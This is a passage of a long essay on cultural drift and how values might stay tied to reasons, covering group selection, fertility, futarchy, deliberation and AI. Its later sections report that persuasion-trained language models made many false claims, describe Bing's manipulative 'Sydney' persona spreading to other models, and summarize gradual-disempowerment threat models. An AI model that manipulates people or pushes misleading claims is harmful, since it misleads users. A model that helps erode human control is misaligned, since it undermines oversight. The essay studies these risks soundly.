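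Which groups were dying also matters. Turchin points out that most fighting in New Guinea was between clans that spoke the same language. The island has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that whole language groups rarely replaced one another. On the Eurasian steppe, where no mountains or forests protected the losers, a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometres.

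Neighbouring villages often had the same religion and much the same ideas about marriage, which is a problem for Hanson's picture of hundreds of thousands of competing peasant cultures. If one village replaced another, that tested their differences but not the values they shared. For those deeper values, the number of independent trials may have been closer to the number of languages or religions than to the number of villages.

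### How quick the correction was

Hanson could reply that he cares less about how long a good custom takes to spread than about how selection removes bad ones. At the median extinction rate of 16.7 per cent per generation, a New Guinea clan would last about 150 years on average. A custom that doubled the risk would cut this to about 75 years. It is then fair to say that small groups that made very serious mistakes died out "quickly".

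Smaller mistakes could last much longer. If a custom raised a group's risk of extinction from 15 to 18 per cent per generation, the ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it would take almost 500 years to halve, which is too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice.

Slow correction can still strongly limit drift over a long enough period. That ratio falls by about 13 per cent a century. In the earlier model of a drifting value, a pull of about 1 per cent a century was enough to matter over ten thousand years. The two percentages measure different things, but comparing them suggests that even modest selection among clans could keep customs within limits for millennia, provided the best customs stayed the same.

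That condition probably held fairly well while the world's population took a thousand years to double, but it does not hold now. Even if people restored the competition of the New Guinea highlands, it would take centuries to adjust norms to circumstances that change every few decades. The speed of change would therefore be a problem even if selection had never weakened.

### Copying the neighbours

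Groups can also improve by imitating each other, without anyone dying or fleeing. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson extended a standard model of imitation to a population divided into groups, and found that norms that help a group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions. Imitation can also combine useful norms that began in different places. But when one group destroys another, any good customs that only the losers had may disappear.

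People can copy a group they never meet if they know about its norms. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study in the Amazon, mentions that early Christian mutual aid may have spread because people imitated a successful group. It also notes that people may copy any norm they like from such a group, whether or not that norm contributed to the group's success. Nothing Human lists suits, golf and grass lawns as things the world copied from Britain when Britain was winning.

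Imitation probably works least well on the norms that worry Hanson. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson cite research showing that an idea spreads more easily between cultures if people can see its effects and try it out. Both are hard with family organization. A village can test a neighbour's plough in one season, but it would have to follow the neighbour's marriage rules for generations to see how they affect grandchildren.

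Copying successful individuals can also harm the group. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes experiments in which people played games for money and could copy one another. They often copied the players who earned the most, who tended to be the most selfish, and cooperation fell. For imitation to benefit a group, its members have to compare whole groups as well as the people around them.

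### Harmful customs that lasted

If competition had removed bad customs efficiently, anthropologists would have found few of them in small societies with hostile neighbours. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that anthropologists had found many but had been too ready to excuse them. He called a custom maladaptive if it compromised people's wellbeing. The Kirkus review of the book mentions food taboos that led to poor diets and religious beliefs that kept people afraid.

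The anthropologist David Kertzer, reviewing *Sick Societies* for *The Washington Post*, sympathized with its aim but complained that many of the examples were not representative of small societies. For instance, the book discusses foot-binding and the burning of widows, which are best known from China and India.

Edgerton's definition also differs from Hanson's, which concerns survival rather than wellbeing. Foot-binding crippled girls for centuries, but China remained one of the world's largest and richest civilizations. Such cases don't refute the claim that competition kept cultures adaptive in Hanson's sense.

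The Marind-anim of southern New Guinea are a better test, because one of their customs seems to have reduced births. They believed that semen promoted fertility, and their rites required a bride to have intercourse with many men. Edgerton thought this left many women infertile. They were also formidable raiders and made up some of the loss by capturing children from other peoples. Selection acted on their whole way of life, so success in war could preserve a custom that would otherwise have ruined them.

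Other anthropologists reply that outsiders often fail to see what a custom is for. Among the Beng of West Africa, mothers make babies drink water before letting them nurse, and give them herbal enemas. Alma Gottlieb, who lived in a Beng village, thought these practices made sense only within Beng religious ideas. Sarah Hrdy, who studies the evolution of motherhood, also saw a practical benefit, since a baby who accepts water and stays clean is easier to leave with someone else while its mother works in the fields. That is plausible, but unclean water can make a baby ill, and a clever observer can find some benefit in almost any custom.

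The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Human Cultures Are Primarily Adaptive at the Group Level* defends the search for hidden functions but accepts that some traits arose by chance, spread alongside useful ones or suited a past environment, so researchers must judge each case separately. *Sick Societies* treats badly damaged societies as a small minority but holds that every society keeps some practices that harm at least some of its members. Both views are compatible with selection that removed the worst failures but left many smaller ones.

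### Why people keep copying bad customs

*Does Biology Constrain Culture* (Rogers, 1988) sets out an argument that evolution should have made people better at rejecting harmful customs. Its critics call this the argument from natural origins. According to the argument, if culture tended to reduce people's reproductive success, natural selection would have changed or destroyed the capacity for culture. Since that capacity survived, cultural behaviour should generally help people reproduce.

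Boyd and Richerson answer that copying can still be risky even if selection makes it worthwhile on average. Their main example is the kayak. A young Arctic hunter could try one or two changes to the design, but he could never work out the whole boat himself, because the frame, skins and joints can vary in too many ways. He did best by copying his elders and changing very little. Over many generations, small improvements added up to a boat that weighed as little as 15 kilograms and could cross rough, freezing seas.

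The same trust leaves people open to bad ideas. Boyd and Richerson compare it to judging food by its taste. Bitterness is a useful sign of poison, but some poisons aren't bitter, and cooking makes some bitter plants edible. Detecting every poison would take a chemistry laboratory on the tongue. A person who can't tell whether witchcraft works, what causes malaria or how many husbands a woman should have will usually do best to follow custom, but will sometimes pick up a harmful belief that way. Selection can reduce this harm, but it can't eliminate it without also eliminating the benefits of culture.

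*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* questions explanations that assume people copy blindly. It notes that even fish and birds choose when and whom to copy, and that people in experiments adjust their copying to what benefits them. If copying kept leading people into harmful behaviour, selection should favour those who copied more carefully.

This objection is good where people can see what works, as in an experimental game that lasts an hour. It is weaker for shared norms, whose effects appear so slowly that even careful copying helps little. Boyd and Richerson's explanation is most convincing for these norms, and it implies that the societies of 1700 held many harmful beliefs, despite the wars and famines that might have removed them.

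### The Bengalese finch

Hanson expects values to get worse as selection weakens, but a trait under weaker selection can also become more elaborate. The Bengalese finch is a domesticated form of the white-rumped munia, an Asian songbird. Breeders in Japan have kept it for about 250 years, choosing birds mainly for white plumage and good parenting and paying little attention to song. Yet domestic males vary the order of their notes, which makes their song more complex than that of wild males, who sing much the same sequence every time.

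Kazuo Okanoya, a Japanese biologist, and his colleagues have studied both birds for decades. In one experiment, each kind raised chicks of the other. Munias copied munia songs very accurately and finch songs less well, while the domestic finches copied both moderately well. Domestication seems to have weakened an inherited bias towards one kind of song, so that learning played a larger part.

One explanation is that a wild male has to be recognizable to females of his own species and must avoid attracting predators. In a cage neither matters, so the song was free to vary. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has suggested that a similar relaxation helped human language evolve. Another explanation is that selection by mates replaced selection by predators, since females respond more strongly to complex songs. Breeders may also have changed the song by accident if they favoured calm birds, since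 young birds under less stress may learn better.

If the second explanation is right, the finch's trait was still under selection, and the case would resemble Hanson's account of fashion, in which people compete for admiration once the need to survive no longer restricts them. Under either explanation, safety allowed something richer to develop, as it might with art, manners or moral thought in a secure civilization.

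The analogy has limits. A male finch can vary his song alone and females can judge it immediately, unlike a shared norm. The finches also had keepers who fed them and let them breed however they sang, whereas a civilization that became too elaborate to look after itself would have no keeper.

### What has happened to fertility

Fertility is the best-measured case of a shared norm that may have become maladaptive. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put the world average at about 2.25 births per woman, roughly one fewer than in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, the level at which a population with low child mortality replaces itself. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. If it stayed there, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. The United Nations expected world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline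 slowly.

Part of this fall in births looks like a sensible adjustment. When most children survive, a couple who want two adult children no longer need to have five or six. That can explain a fall to about two births per woman, but not to well below two, which shrinks the population even if every child survives.

Even then, a culture can last with few births if it attracts other people's children. In the seventeenth century more people died in London than were born there, but the city grew because migrants kept arriving and became Londoners. Boyd and Richerson mention the Shakers, a celibate American sect that died away because it failed to recruit. Modern urban culture has recruited extremely well. But once fertility is low everywhere, there will be few people left to recruit, and a culture that has absorbed all the others has no outsiders to replace its losses.

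### Whether the Amish and the Haredim will take over

Hanson expects selection to eventually correct low fertility through the growth of insular religious groups. North America has about 400,000 Amish. If they continued to double every twenty years, they would number ten billion in a little under three centuries. The Haredim, who number well over a million in Israel alone, would reach that number sooner.

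This forecast requires both large families and children who stay. The table shows how growth depends on each, assuming that a generation is twenty-five years, everyone who stays has a family, and nobody joins from outside.

| Children per couple | Share who stay | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 19 years |
| 6 | 50% | 43 years |
| 3 | 85% | 71 years |
| 6 | 30% | Never; the group shrinks |

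The first row is close to the Amish today, since studies typically find that about 85 per cent or more of their children join the church. But Hanson's forecast needs these conditions to last for about fifteen doublings, and birth rates have already fallen in other religious groups. Haredi women in Israel averaged about 7.5 children in the early 2000s and about 6.5 by 2020. Among the Hutterites, who live communally in North America, married women averaged around ten children in the mid-twentieth century and roughly half that by the century's end.

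Growing much larger would change these groups. A few hundred thousand Amish can buy farmland and sell furniture in a large, peaceful society that defends them. A hundred million would have to run much of that society themselves, which would make it harder to stay apart from it.

*Our Big Oops* compares the growth of insular, fertile groups such as the Amish to that of the early Christians, who doubled about as fast for three centuries and took over the Roman Empire. The comparison is weaker than it looks because early Christians gained a large share of their numbers by converting adults, while the Amish convert hardly anyone. Insular groups also lose members to the wider culture. *Nothing Human* remarks that many of the most open-minded and curious people its author knows are recently descended from such groups.

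### Whether fertility will recover by inheritance

High fertility might also return without any separate group taking over. In 2019 the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued that standard population forecasts overlook the tendency of people from large families to have more children. Suppose ten women have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 children. The average woman has 1.8 children, but the average child comes from a family with about 2.7 children, because large families contribute more children. If the next generation inherits a fifth of that difference, its women will have about 2.0 children on average.

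Collins and Page built this effect into a model of populations that had moved from high to low fertility. In their model, fertility tends to rise again instead of settling at a low level, and world population grows larger than the United Nations expects. Their reasoning applies whether children inherit the tendency through genes or learn it at home.

In 2022 Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied that inheritance of this kind does not guarantee long-term growth, for two reasons. First, families may pass on their preferences too weakly. Suppose some couples have four children, but only 45 per cent of those children keep the preference for large families. Each couple then has 1.8 children who share it. If all other couples have 1.5 children, the group that prefers large families settles at about 12 per cent of the population, and the whole population shrinks by a tenth each generation. Second,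 fertility is falling in the high-fertility groups too, and in some it may fall below replacement.

The two papers agree on the arithmetic of inheritance but disagree about its likely effect on fertility. History gives some support to Arenberg and colleagues, since people from large families were always over-represented in the next generation, and fertility still fell for two centuries. Collins and Page can answer that inherited differences matter more now that contraception lets people have the number of children they want. The fall could also slow once nearly everyone has been exposed to the influences that caused it. Forecasts to 2100 depend heavily on which view is right.

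Over a reflection lasting ten thousand years, some existing or new group might at some point have enough children, and keep enough of them loyal, to become the majority. Selection for fertility and loyalty does not favour careful reflection, so the people who finished the reflection might descend mainly from those who had ignored it.

### What remains in a peaceful world

The evidence supports a weaker version of Hanson's first premise. Competition could destroy small groups with ruinous customs within a few generations, and imitation could sometimes spread useful norms faster than that. But competition acted slowly on small mistakes, weakly on values that neighbouring cultures all shared, and hardly at all on harm that didn't weaken a culture.

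Peace has removed most of the first kind of correction. Countries and firms still copy those that do well, but as countries become more alike, they have fewer different models to copy. Cultures still differ in how many children they have and how many of those children stay, but these differences select only for certain values.

Some norms should also outlast the competition that produced them. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* distinguishes norms that group members enforce on one another from burdensome institutions that survive only because of rivalry. Where people punish those who break a norm, keeping it is in each person's interest even if the group has no enemies. Without rivals, the burdensome institutions would probably become simpler and less demanding. A peaceful civilization might therefore soon lose the willingness to die in battle but retain the habit of keeping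 promises for as long as neighbours punished those who broke them.

Enforcement of this kind offers only limited protection against drift, because it can hold almost any norm in place, even an absurd one. Richerson and Boyd's example is wearing a necktie to work. If fashion or a shared shock changes a norm and people begin to punish anyone who keeps to the old one, enforcement will hold the new norm just as firmly.

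## What could tie changes in values to reasons

Enforcement holds people to a norm whether or not there are good reasons for it. People who worry about drift have proposed anchors that might tie changes in values to reasons: a fixed goal, organized argument, better methods in philosophy, limits on how far a society may depart from its present values, and competition among AI systems. For each, we can ask what it would pull values towards, how it would do so, and whether it could drift too.

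### A goal that betting markets pursue

Hanson's favourite remedy is futarchy, a form of government he has promoted for about 25 years. People choose a measure of how well their country is doing, and the government uses betting markets to choose policies. Suppose a country scores itself from 0 to 100, and someone proposes a child allowance. Traders buy and sell two assets that pay according to the country's later score, one if the government adopts the allowance and the other if it doesn't. The market refunds all trades in the asset for the rejected option. If the first asset trades at 62 and the second at 60, traders expect the allowance to add two points, so the government adopts it. Anyone who can predict the score more accurately can make money by correcting the price.

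*Culture-Guiding Futarchy* proposes giving perhaps 30 per cent of the measure to a long-term goal that a collapsing civilization would miss, such as having a million people living in space, or achieving immortality, as early as possible. The rest would go to ordinary aims such as peace, income, respect and leisure. Hanson would prefer people to value the adaptive success of their groups directly, but he thinks few will. A concrete goal might work nearly as well, because policies that lead to collapse would also delay the goal.

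The weights can determine whether a policy passes. For example, a shorter working week might raise the score for ordinary aims by 2 points and lower the score for the long-term goal by 5. With a weight of 30 per cent on the long-term goal, the weighted total falls by 0.1 points and the policy fails. With 25 per cent, the total rises by 0.25 points and it passes. Hanson suggests using test markets to find which goal and weight would best prevent collapse. People, not markets, would still have to decide how much leisure they are willing to give up to prevent it.

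Futarchy therefore ties beliefs about policy to evidence but doesn't tie the choice of goal to reasons. A trader who is convinced that settling space is pointless can't profit from that conviction. They have to object through whatever political process sets the measure, where fashion has its usual influence.

Hanson argues that people must treat the goal as sacred. They might abandon a mundane goal once it required sacrifices, but *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* describes a hypothetical community proud to make those sacrifices and ashamed to give up the goal. The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, a profile of Hanson, mentions pyramids and temples as visible projects that once inspired people to cooperate, and settling space might do the same.

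Pyramids are not an encouraging example, since Egypt's kings stopped building them more than a thousand years before their civilization ended. In Hanson's poll on modern value change, the top-ranked cause was that people came to doubt the supernatural beliefs behind their old values. A goal that an economist had recommended for its useful side effects might be even harder to keep sacred. Once a million people lived in space, the goal would also be met, and someone would have to choose the next one. Over ten thousand years this could happen many times, each time according to the values of the day. Supporters of a long reflection have another reason to be cautious, because the space goal would reward a civilization for hurrying towards one of the steps that Ord wants to delay.

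Hanson admits that even the best experts have little idea which policies would change a culture cheaply enough to prevent collapse. He wants to practise on companies first. Linked markets would estimate a firm's future share price, measures of its culture and the effects of particular decisions, and employees, customers and investors could each bet on the connections they understood best. He says that firms now stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for less than twenty years, and that most of them fall because their cultures go bad. One of his readers suggested that they instead regress to the mean, because firms reach the index partly through luck that doesn't last. If so, firms offer less cultural decay to learn from than Hanson thinks. Civilizations also have no equivalent of a share price, which provides a daily measure of how a firm is doing.

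Hanson thinks the hardest part will be persuading people to value adaptation, even indirectly. A society would have to make this change in its values before futarchy could stop them from moving in the wrong direction.

### Organized argument

Argument is the most direct way to tie values to reasons. Experiments in which ordinary people discuss a question under good conditions give some idea of how much argument can do. In a Deliberative Poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. Over a weekend, the participants then discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, question experts from opposing sides, and answer the survey again.

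In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought just over 500 American voters to Texas for four days and compared them with a control group that stayed at home. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from about 80 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about 60 to 20 per cent. These changes suggest that the pull of argument, in terms of the earlier model of a wandering value, can be much stronger than 1 per cent a century, at least on questions of policy.

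A large change might still come from social pressure, in which case each group's movement should depend on who was in it. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn tested this in 2022 using 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls. The groups did not routinely become more uniform, move to the nearer extreme, or adopt the views of their more privileged members. In each of three early polls on electricity in different parts of Texas, the share of people willing to pay more for renewable energy rose by more than twenty percentage points.

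A different design produced the opposite result. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of like-minded people in two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, without the briefing papers and experts of a Deliberative Poll. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree with one another more.

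Whether separate groups move the same way depends on how the discussion is set up. This makes agreement among the groups in a Deliberative Poll harder to interpret, because they all read the same briefing and hear the same experts. They might have changed their views because of good reasons or because of how the material was selected. The organizers try to prevent bias by having people with opposing views approve the briefing. This works for disputes that are already public, but nobody will object to an error that nobody has noticed yet.

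The effect also seems to shrink once people have thought about a question. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues ran a poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in which half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then expanding the airport, and half discussed them in the opposite order. Discussion changed opinions substantially on revenue sharing, which few had considered before, but only slightly on the airport, a familiar local dispute. Some of the large effects elsewhere may therefore come from people thinking about a policy for the first time. A civilization that had debated the same moral questions for three thousand years might change its views much less after another weekend of discussion.

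### AI as mediator and as persuader

AI could make such discussions cheap enough for everyone to take part. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small British group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best predicted support overall. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

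The revised statements reflected minority criticisms, but support for the majority's position also grew. The majority may usually have had the better arguments, or people may have given way when they saw a fair-minded statement of what most of the group believed. The experiment measured agreement, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

In other experiments, a language model argued with people directly. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Their 2025 follow-up found that the effect depended on the model giving facts and evidence. So many people do respond to reasons on questions where there are facts to give them.

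In the largest study, the methods that made language models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Conversations full of factual claims persuaded people most, but many of those claims were wrong. In the terms of the selection models, the researchers could deliberately increase the advantage of a misleading argument over a sound one.

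AI could also weaken the best evidence that argument works: agreement between people who reasoned separately. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* credited moral progress to a network of people with different blind spots, and feared that a few extremely prolific AI systems with similar outputs would come to dominate it. If ten thousand discussion groups use the same model as mediator, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than the opinion of one group. The model's errors would affect all the groups at once, and this kind of shared shock lets chance shift the values of billions of people.

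Even when arguments guide changes in values, the values can still drift, because the kinds of reasons people find convincing also change. Someone in 1600 might have found a quotation from scripture more convincing than an appeal to harm or fairness.

### Whether anyone can check an answer in philosophy

Wei Dai thinks this problem goes deeper than bad habits of debate. Dai sees philosophy as work on confusing questions that people have no explicit, workable method for answering. Once they have such a method, the subject stops being philosophy. Metaphilosophy is the attempt to understand what philosophers are doing well enough to do it better. One human flaw listed in *The Long (Self-)Correction* is that people don't understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know even in principle how to fix many of their other flaws.

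Mathematics is very different. A mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks whether every step follows from the ones before. The check requires no understanding of the proof or trust in its source. AI systems can therefore search for proofs on a huge scale, because failed attempts do no harm and anyone can confirm a successful one. By late 2026 they had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the axioms, so people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

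A similar program could check that a moral argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but people would still disagree about the premises. Suppose someone argues that suffering is bad, that chickens suffer, and that factory farming is therefore wrong unless something outweighs the suffering. Hardly anyone objects to the logic, but people disagree about how much a chicken's suffering counts.

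The reader who compared ethics to factoring a large number also imagined that, after a hundred years of honest work, the person looking for factors meets a hypnotist and wakes up convinced that the answer is 2 × 2. The person thanks the hypnotist for the information. A friend with a calculator can show that the answer is wrong by multiplying the factors, which is much easier than finding them. If the hypnotist had instead changed the person's view of what makes a life good, the friend could offer only their own opinion in response.

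In a 2019 post on metaphilosophy, Dai compared philosophy to a theoretical computer that can keep revising what it has printed. Its answer may eventually become final, but the machine never signals that this has happened. Similarly, a philosophical view that has survived every objection so far might be correct, or the next objection might refute it. People engaged in a long reflection would therefore not know when to stop.

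Dai's claim needs some qualification, because people can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer. The order in which someone reads two moral problems shouldn't affect which actions are wrong, so if a method gives different answers when only the order changes, at least one of them must be wrong. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that order affected the judgements of professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as those of other people. In a second study, asking philosophers to reflect carefully before answering did not remove the effect. These studies detected errors in philosophical judgement without establishing which judgements were right. Researchers could look for methods that pass this kind of test.

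The same concern applies to a whole civilization. Another comment on Dai's post asked whether someone planning to learn everything before settling on an ethical view should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since whatever they learn first will influence how they see the rest. Separate groups could read in different orders and compare their conclusions. Agreement would at least rule out reading order as a source of error, though the comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that all humans share.

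People have also found agreed methods for answering some questions that were once philosophical. For well over a century, mathematicians disagreed about how two gamblers should fairly divide the stakes if they have to stop a game early. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat solved the problem by counting the ways the game could have continued, and nobody now regards it as a matter of opinion. It is unclear whether ethics contains many such problems. One of Dai's readers asked whether the true quality of an experience depends on wanting it beforehand, enjoying it at the time or approving of it afterwards, and whether more reflection could ever settle this. Dai thought it plausible that reflection could, and wanted to find out before anyone made an irreversible choice.

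Another reader thought there was no correct moral theory to find. On this view, tribes with rules such as not killing their own members survived, and moral theories all have serious problems because they are rough summaries of those rules. The reader would replace the search for a moral theory with a shorter list of questions that people need to answer before doing anything irreversible. Deciding which questions belong on the list and what would count as an answer would still require philosophy.

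In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions but thinks it reasonably likely that AI could still do good philosophy. The difficulty is selecting the good answers. A Forethought podcast discussion raises the worry that if people reject AI moral reasoning that sounds weird to them, they may lock in something mediocre. Most people in 1700, for example, would have thought it weird to give women the vote. But a society that accepts weird conclusions from a system it can't check is open to manipulation. Forethought's interview with Dai covers whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will lag dangerously behind their ability in mathematics, science and coding. One reason to expect this is that answers in those subjects are easy to check.

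### Limits on how far values can move

If people can't recognize correct values, they might at least avoid straying far from values they understand. The reader who suggested using the values of 2026 as a fixed standard also made the milder suggestion that society avoid pursuing any set of values too hard. It would begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, reversing climate change, or replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes just as good. This approach would tend to keep values close to the ones people happen to hold now.

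One objection to fixing values in place is that people in earlier ages would have fixed their errors in place too, and some of them tried. The American constitution of 1787 prohibited Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and that clause could not be amended until then. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. War broke out weeks later, and too few states ratified the amendment. If it had taken effect and held, a later majority that had come to see slavery as wrong would have had no lawful way to end it nationally.

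The earlier limit, on Congress's power to ban the import of slaves, did less damage because it had an end date. Congress banned the import from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. But temporary limits give little protection against slow drift. If each generation may renew or revise the limit, each will judge change against the values it started with, and the limit will shift as those values do. A permanent limit avoids this problem, but it also preserves the errors of the people who wrote it.

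Some permanent limits look good in hindsight. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity, and few Germans today want to be free of that rule. But to fix its good values permanently and leave the others open, a society would have to know which ones are good. It could be mistaken, as the supporters of the 1861 amendment were about what needed protecting.

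A limit can slow change without preventing it. Suppose argument pulls a society's values towards the correct ones, and a limit pulls them back towards where they started. The values settle where the two pulls balance:

share of the distance covered = pull of argument / (pull of argument + pull of the limit)

If argument removes 3 per cent of the remaining distance each century and the limit removes 1 per cent of the departure, society gets three-quarters of the way to the correct values. If argument removes 1 per cent and the limit 5 per cent, it gets only a sixth of the way. A limit therefore does little harm where argument is strong but a lot where it is weak. Argument is weakest against errors that people find hard to see, and those may be the ones that most need correcting.

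Restricting actions but leaving opinions free might help, and this is roughly what Ord wants for radical steps. People in 1700 could then have argued themselves out of any error, provided they had not already acted on it irreversibly. But if each change in practice also needs nearly everyone's agreement, those who benefit from an existing wrong can block its removal. Slave owners could have blocked abolition this way even if slaves' opinions had counted, because agreement would have been needed to end slavery but not to continue it.

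### Keeping communities apart

Another way to limit the damage is to let values change separately in different cultures. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* includes an option called "Fragment World", which would divide humanity into dozens or more insular cultures that still traded but had much less travel and conversation between them. In Hanson's polls, it was one of the two top-ranked ways to repair cultural evolution, along with letting capitalism govern all cultural choices, including marriage, children and law. In October 2026, however, Hanson was looking for ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". He thinks that without new ways to do this, civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely.

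Separation gives a civilization more attempts at finding good values, but it doesn't move values in any particular direction. If each community has a one in ten chance of ending up with good values, ten independent communities have a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. People would then have to recognize which one it was, and each community would judge the others by its own values. Independence also makes agreement more informative. If communities that had hardly spoken for a thousand years all came to reject the same practice, they could not simply have copied one another, though they might have responded to the same human nature or to similar technology.

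Isolation would also prevent people with different blind spots from correcting each other through argument. A compromise might be to keep communities separate for long periods and then compare their conclusions, much as scientists run experiments independently before they share results. Over thousands of years, though, someone would have to stop the communities from merging, because many people would want to leave, read foreign books or marry outsiders. A world authority strong enough to prevent this would have its own culture, with no rival to correct it.

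### Letting AI firms compete

Hanson's newest suggestion would bring back selection without subjecting people to it. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026), he says he has become a bit more optimistic about solving drift if human-level AI or emulations of human brains arrive before the present civilization falls. Most people don't want capitalism to control much more of human life, but they seem more willing to let it run the world of AIs. AI firms whose cultures worked badly would go bankrupt, and other firms would copy the cultures that worked well.

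This selection could be fast. A norm with a 1 per cent advantage, which took 23,000 years to spread through a population that copied once a generation, would take two and a half years to spread among AI firms that copied one another every day.

Hanson thinks that two attitudes could block this solution. If people love AIs too much, they may protect them from market pressure as they protect humans. If people fear AIs too much, they may require them to follow human culture, and the AIs' values would then drift along with ours. He hopes for a middle attitude in which AIs seem neither sacred nor satanic. People who answered his polls were less hopeful, ranking a version of this future last among his eight ways to repair cultural evolution. In that version, competition drives wages down to subsistence while AIs freely develop their own cultures.

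A reader of the post asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to leave humans out. The same reader said "adaptive" could describe an AI that is good at making money for its owner, a culture that is good at spreading, or a way of life that is good at producing children. Rich capitalist countries are good at making money but bad at producing children. Another reader doubted that markets could be a fixed standard, because successful AI firms would reshape the products, habits and markets that did the selecting. Competition would still eliminate the losers, but the criteria for winning could drift.

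Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a similar warning in their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well only because they needed human participation. A firm has to please customers and keep its workers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If machines become better than people at nearly all of these roles, companies and governments can prosper without serving people, even if no AI ever rebels.

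In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) applies the argument to culture. In the past, ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear along with their communities, which Sahoo calls a weak but real guardrail. Ideas that spread among AIs don't need healthy human communities. Sahoo expects people to lose influence as AIs produce more of what people read and watch, choose which of it reaches them, and replace other people as the companions they work out their beliefs with. AI output then becomes training data for later AIs, and this loop can run without anyone checking whether it serves human interests.

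Sahoo's example is Sydney, an unstable and manipulative persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users found Sydney fascinating and wrote about it, their writing could enter the training data of later models, and researchers found it easy to make other companies' models behave similarly. But people did much of the selecting by choosing to write about Sydney, so the example shows how a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems, but not that it can do so without human interest.

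*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A revolt over lost jobs, for example, might interrupt that progress. Sahoo would answer that people notice when they can't find work, but may not notice a change in culture, because they experience it as a change in what they want.

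Hanson and Kulveit's group both expect competition among AIs to shape AI cultures strongly, making them favour whatever helps AI firms succeed. Hanson counts this as a solution because he wants a civilization that lasts. But this competition would preserve open inquiry, which he prizes most in our culture, only if open inquiry helped those firms succeed, and it would preserve human friendship only if someone had the resources to keep it.

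### Judging the anchor

Sahoo proposes to guard against capture by measuring it. An index would combine the human shares of cultural production, of decisions about what people see, and of social interaction with a measure of cultural diversity. A sharp fall in any of the four within twelve months would trigger a review. If the trigger were five percentage points, a measure could fall by four points a year, from 80 to 40 in a decade, without setting it off. Sahoo also wants fixed floors and warning thresholds, which would catch a slow decline. Citizens' assemblies would set them and meet again every eighteen months. The members would come from the culture they were supposed to protect, so if people had grown used to AI companions and AI films, the members might lower the thresholds and feel they were updating an old-fashioned rule.

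Every anchor that people maintain on purpose depends on the values they hold at the time. They use those values to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing, the argument is good, the philosophical method works or the limit should stay. If they check those values against a further standard, they need some reason to trust that standard too, and this regress has no obvious end.

Selection avoids the regress because it works whether or not anyone approves of it. Human nature is also partly independent of approval, since people feel hunger and pain without first endorsing them. A civilization with advanced genetic engineering could change human nature too, however. Both push values towards what survives or what comes naturally, and people would still have to judge whether either is good.

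The regress need not make deliberate anchors useless, because an anchor that drifts slowly still helps. Suppose the 5 per cent anchor in the earlier model starts in the correct position but takes independent random steps a fifth as large as the value's. After ten thousand years, the value is typically 0.36 from the correct position, compared with 0.32 with a fixed anchor and 1.0 with no anchor. After a million years, the typical distance is 2.0 with the drifting anchor, 0.32 with a fixed one and 10 with none. A standard that changes much more slowly than the values it governs is therefore nearly as good as a permanent one for a reflection of ordinary length.

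That result depends on the anchor's steps being independent of the value's. If a new ideology changes both what people value and the standards they use to judge their values, the anchor moves with the values and doesn't pull them back. This happens when judges read an old constitution according to the new ideology, or when people reinterpret a sacred goal. Several anchors that are unlikely to fail for the same reason should therefore be safer than one strong anchor. Examples are a community on the other side of the world, which may not share the ideology, and a text in a dead language, which is hard to rewrite.

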